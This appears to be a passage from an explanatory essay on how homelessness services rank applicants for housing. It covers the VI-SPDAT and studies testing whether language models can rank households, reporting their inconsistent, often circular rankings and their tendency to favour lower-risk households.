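Some information about the matching process remains secret in Los Angeles, partly to stop people from gaming it. Secrecy may discourage exaggeration, but it also leaves honest people unsure which painful facts would help them. Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* that experts criticized the VI-SPDAT for oversimplifying people's circumstances, and that its withdrawal began in December 2020.

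Another option is to use government records instead of applicants' own answers, as one tool mentioned by Johnston and colleagues already does. An applicant then cannot lose priority by not mentioning a hospital stay. But someone who never went to hospital may look healthier than she is, and she may have no chance to correct the record.

### Language models that rank households

Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models could take over this kind of triage. They first showed eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of household profiles from St. Louis. For each pair, the models had to choose which household got a scarce place in transitional housing and which went to an emergency shelter. Sometimes the models also saw how likely each household was to become homeless again.

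Given only these predictions, seven of the eight models tended to choose the household at lower risk, and only GPT-3.5 consistently chose the one at higher risk. US policy requires services to take vulnerability into account, so an applicant would expect disclosing hardship to raise her priority. With a model that tends to choose people who are likely to do well, disclosing it could lower her priority. Given only the household details, the models switched between the two approaches from pair to pair, much as members of the public had done in an earlier experiment.

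A second test used confidential questionnaires collected between 2021 and 2024 from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To protect the data, Pokharel and colleagues ran two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model (7 billion), on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and a formula turned its choices into a ranking. The researchers did this twice for each model. The table shows how well each model's two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

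| Households | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different pairs each time. Even so, a family's place in line would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. The rankings also correlated only weakly with VI-SPDAT scores (−0.20 to 0.22), and all of Llama's correlations were negative.

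To compare the rankings with caseworkers' decisions, the researchers calculated how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive housing help above one that did not. A random ranking would do this 50% of the time. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT, about 62% for Llama and 51% to 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%. Caseworkers can offer only the housing available at the time, so even a sound ranking would not match their decisions closely.

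In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers examined consistency more closely, using the St. Louis data and records from an emergency department. They counted circular choices, in which a model puts household A above B, B above C and C above A. If T is the number of such circles and T_max the largest number possible, the consistency score is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

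With five households, at most five of the ten groups of three can be circular, so one circular group gives a score of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The researchers separately measured how closely two complete rankings by the same model agreed.

Among three small models, Llama made the fewest circular choices on all four data sets. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, but it made the most circular choices on three of them. An agency that checked only one of these measures could therefore choose a model that does badly on the other. The current leading models have far more parameters and may rank households much more reliably.

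Neither study tested what happens when an applicant leaves out a fact. The 2025 study gives reason for caution, because "no answer" was often among the entries most strongly associated with a household's place in the ranking. The association was unstable, however. For single adults with "no answer" about where they were living, it reversed direction between Llama's first and second runs. The entry combined refusals with answers that nobody had recorded, and households with blanks may have differed in other ways, so the association does not show that the blank itself changed the ranking.

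Researchers could test this with the same versions as for the woman's job application, changing only one answer, such as whether the person has recently harmed herself. They would also need to rerun unchanged copies, because these models are so inconsistent that a chance difference could look like an effect of leaving the answer out.

### Which public bodies use language models

In none of these cases is a public body known to use a language model to decide benefit claims or rank people for housing, though some may do so. Michigan's MiDAS dates from 2013, years before today's language models were available. The tests in St. Louis used real applicants' answers, but they show only how models would have ranked those people.

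Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles and found them open to an AI matching tool if it was carefully designed and used alongside human decision-makers. The tool they discussed was a statistical system that assigns people to queues for different kinds of help, not a language model.

To fill this gap, agencies would have to disclose more than their use of AI. A model that summarizes a claimant's file for a caseworker could affect the decision by leaving out a hardship, even if the agency says a human decides. The public would need to know which documents the model reads, whether it scores or only summarizes them, and how it handles a missing answer. Indra could then find out whether a balance that includes next week's rent would count against her, and Amir could find out whether the system can accept a wife without a number.
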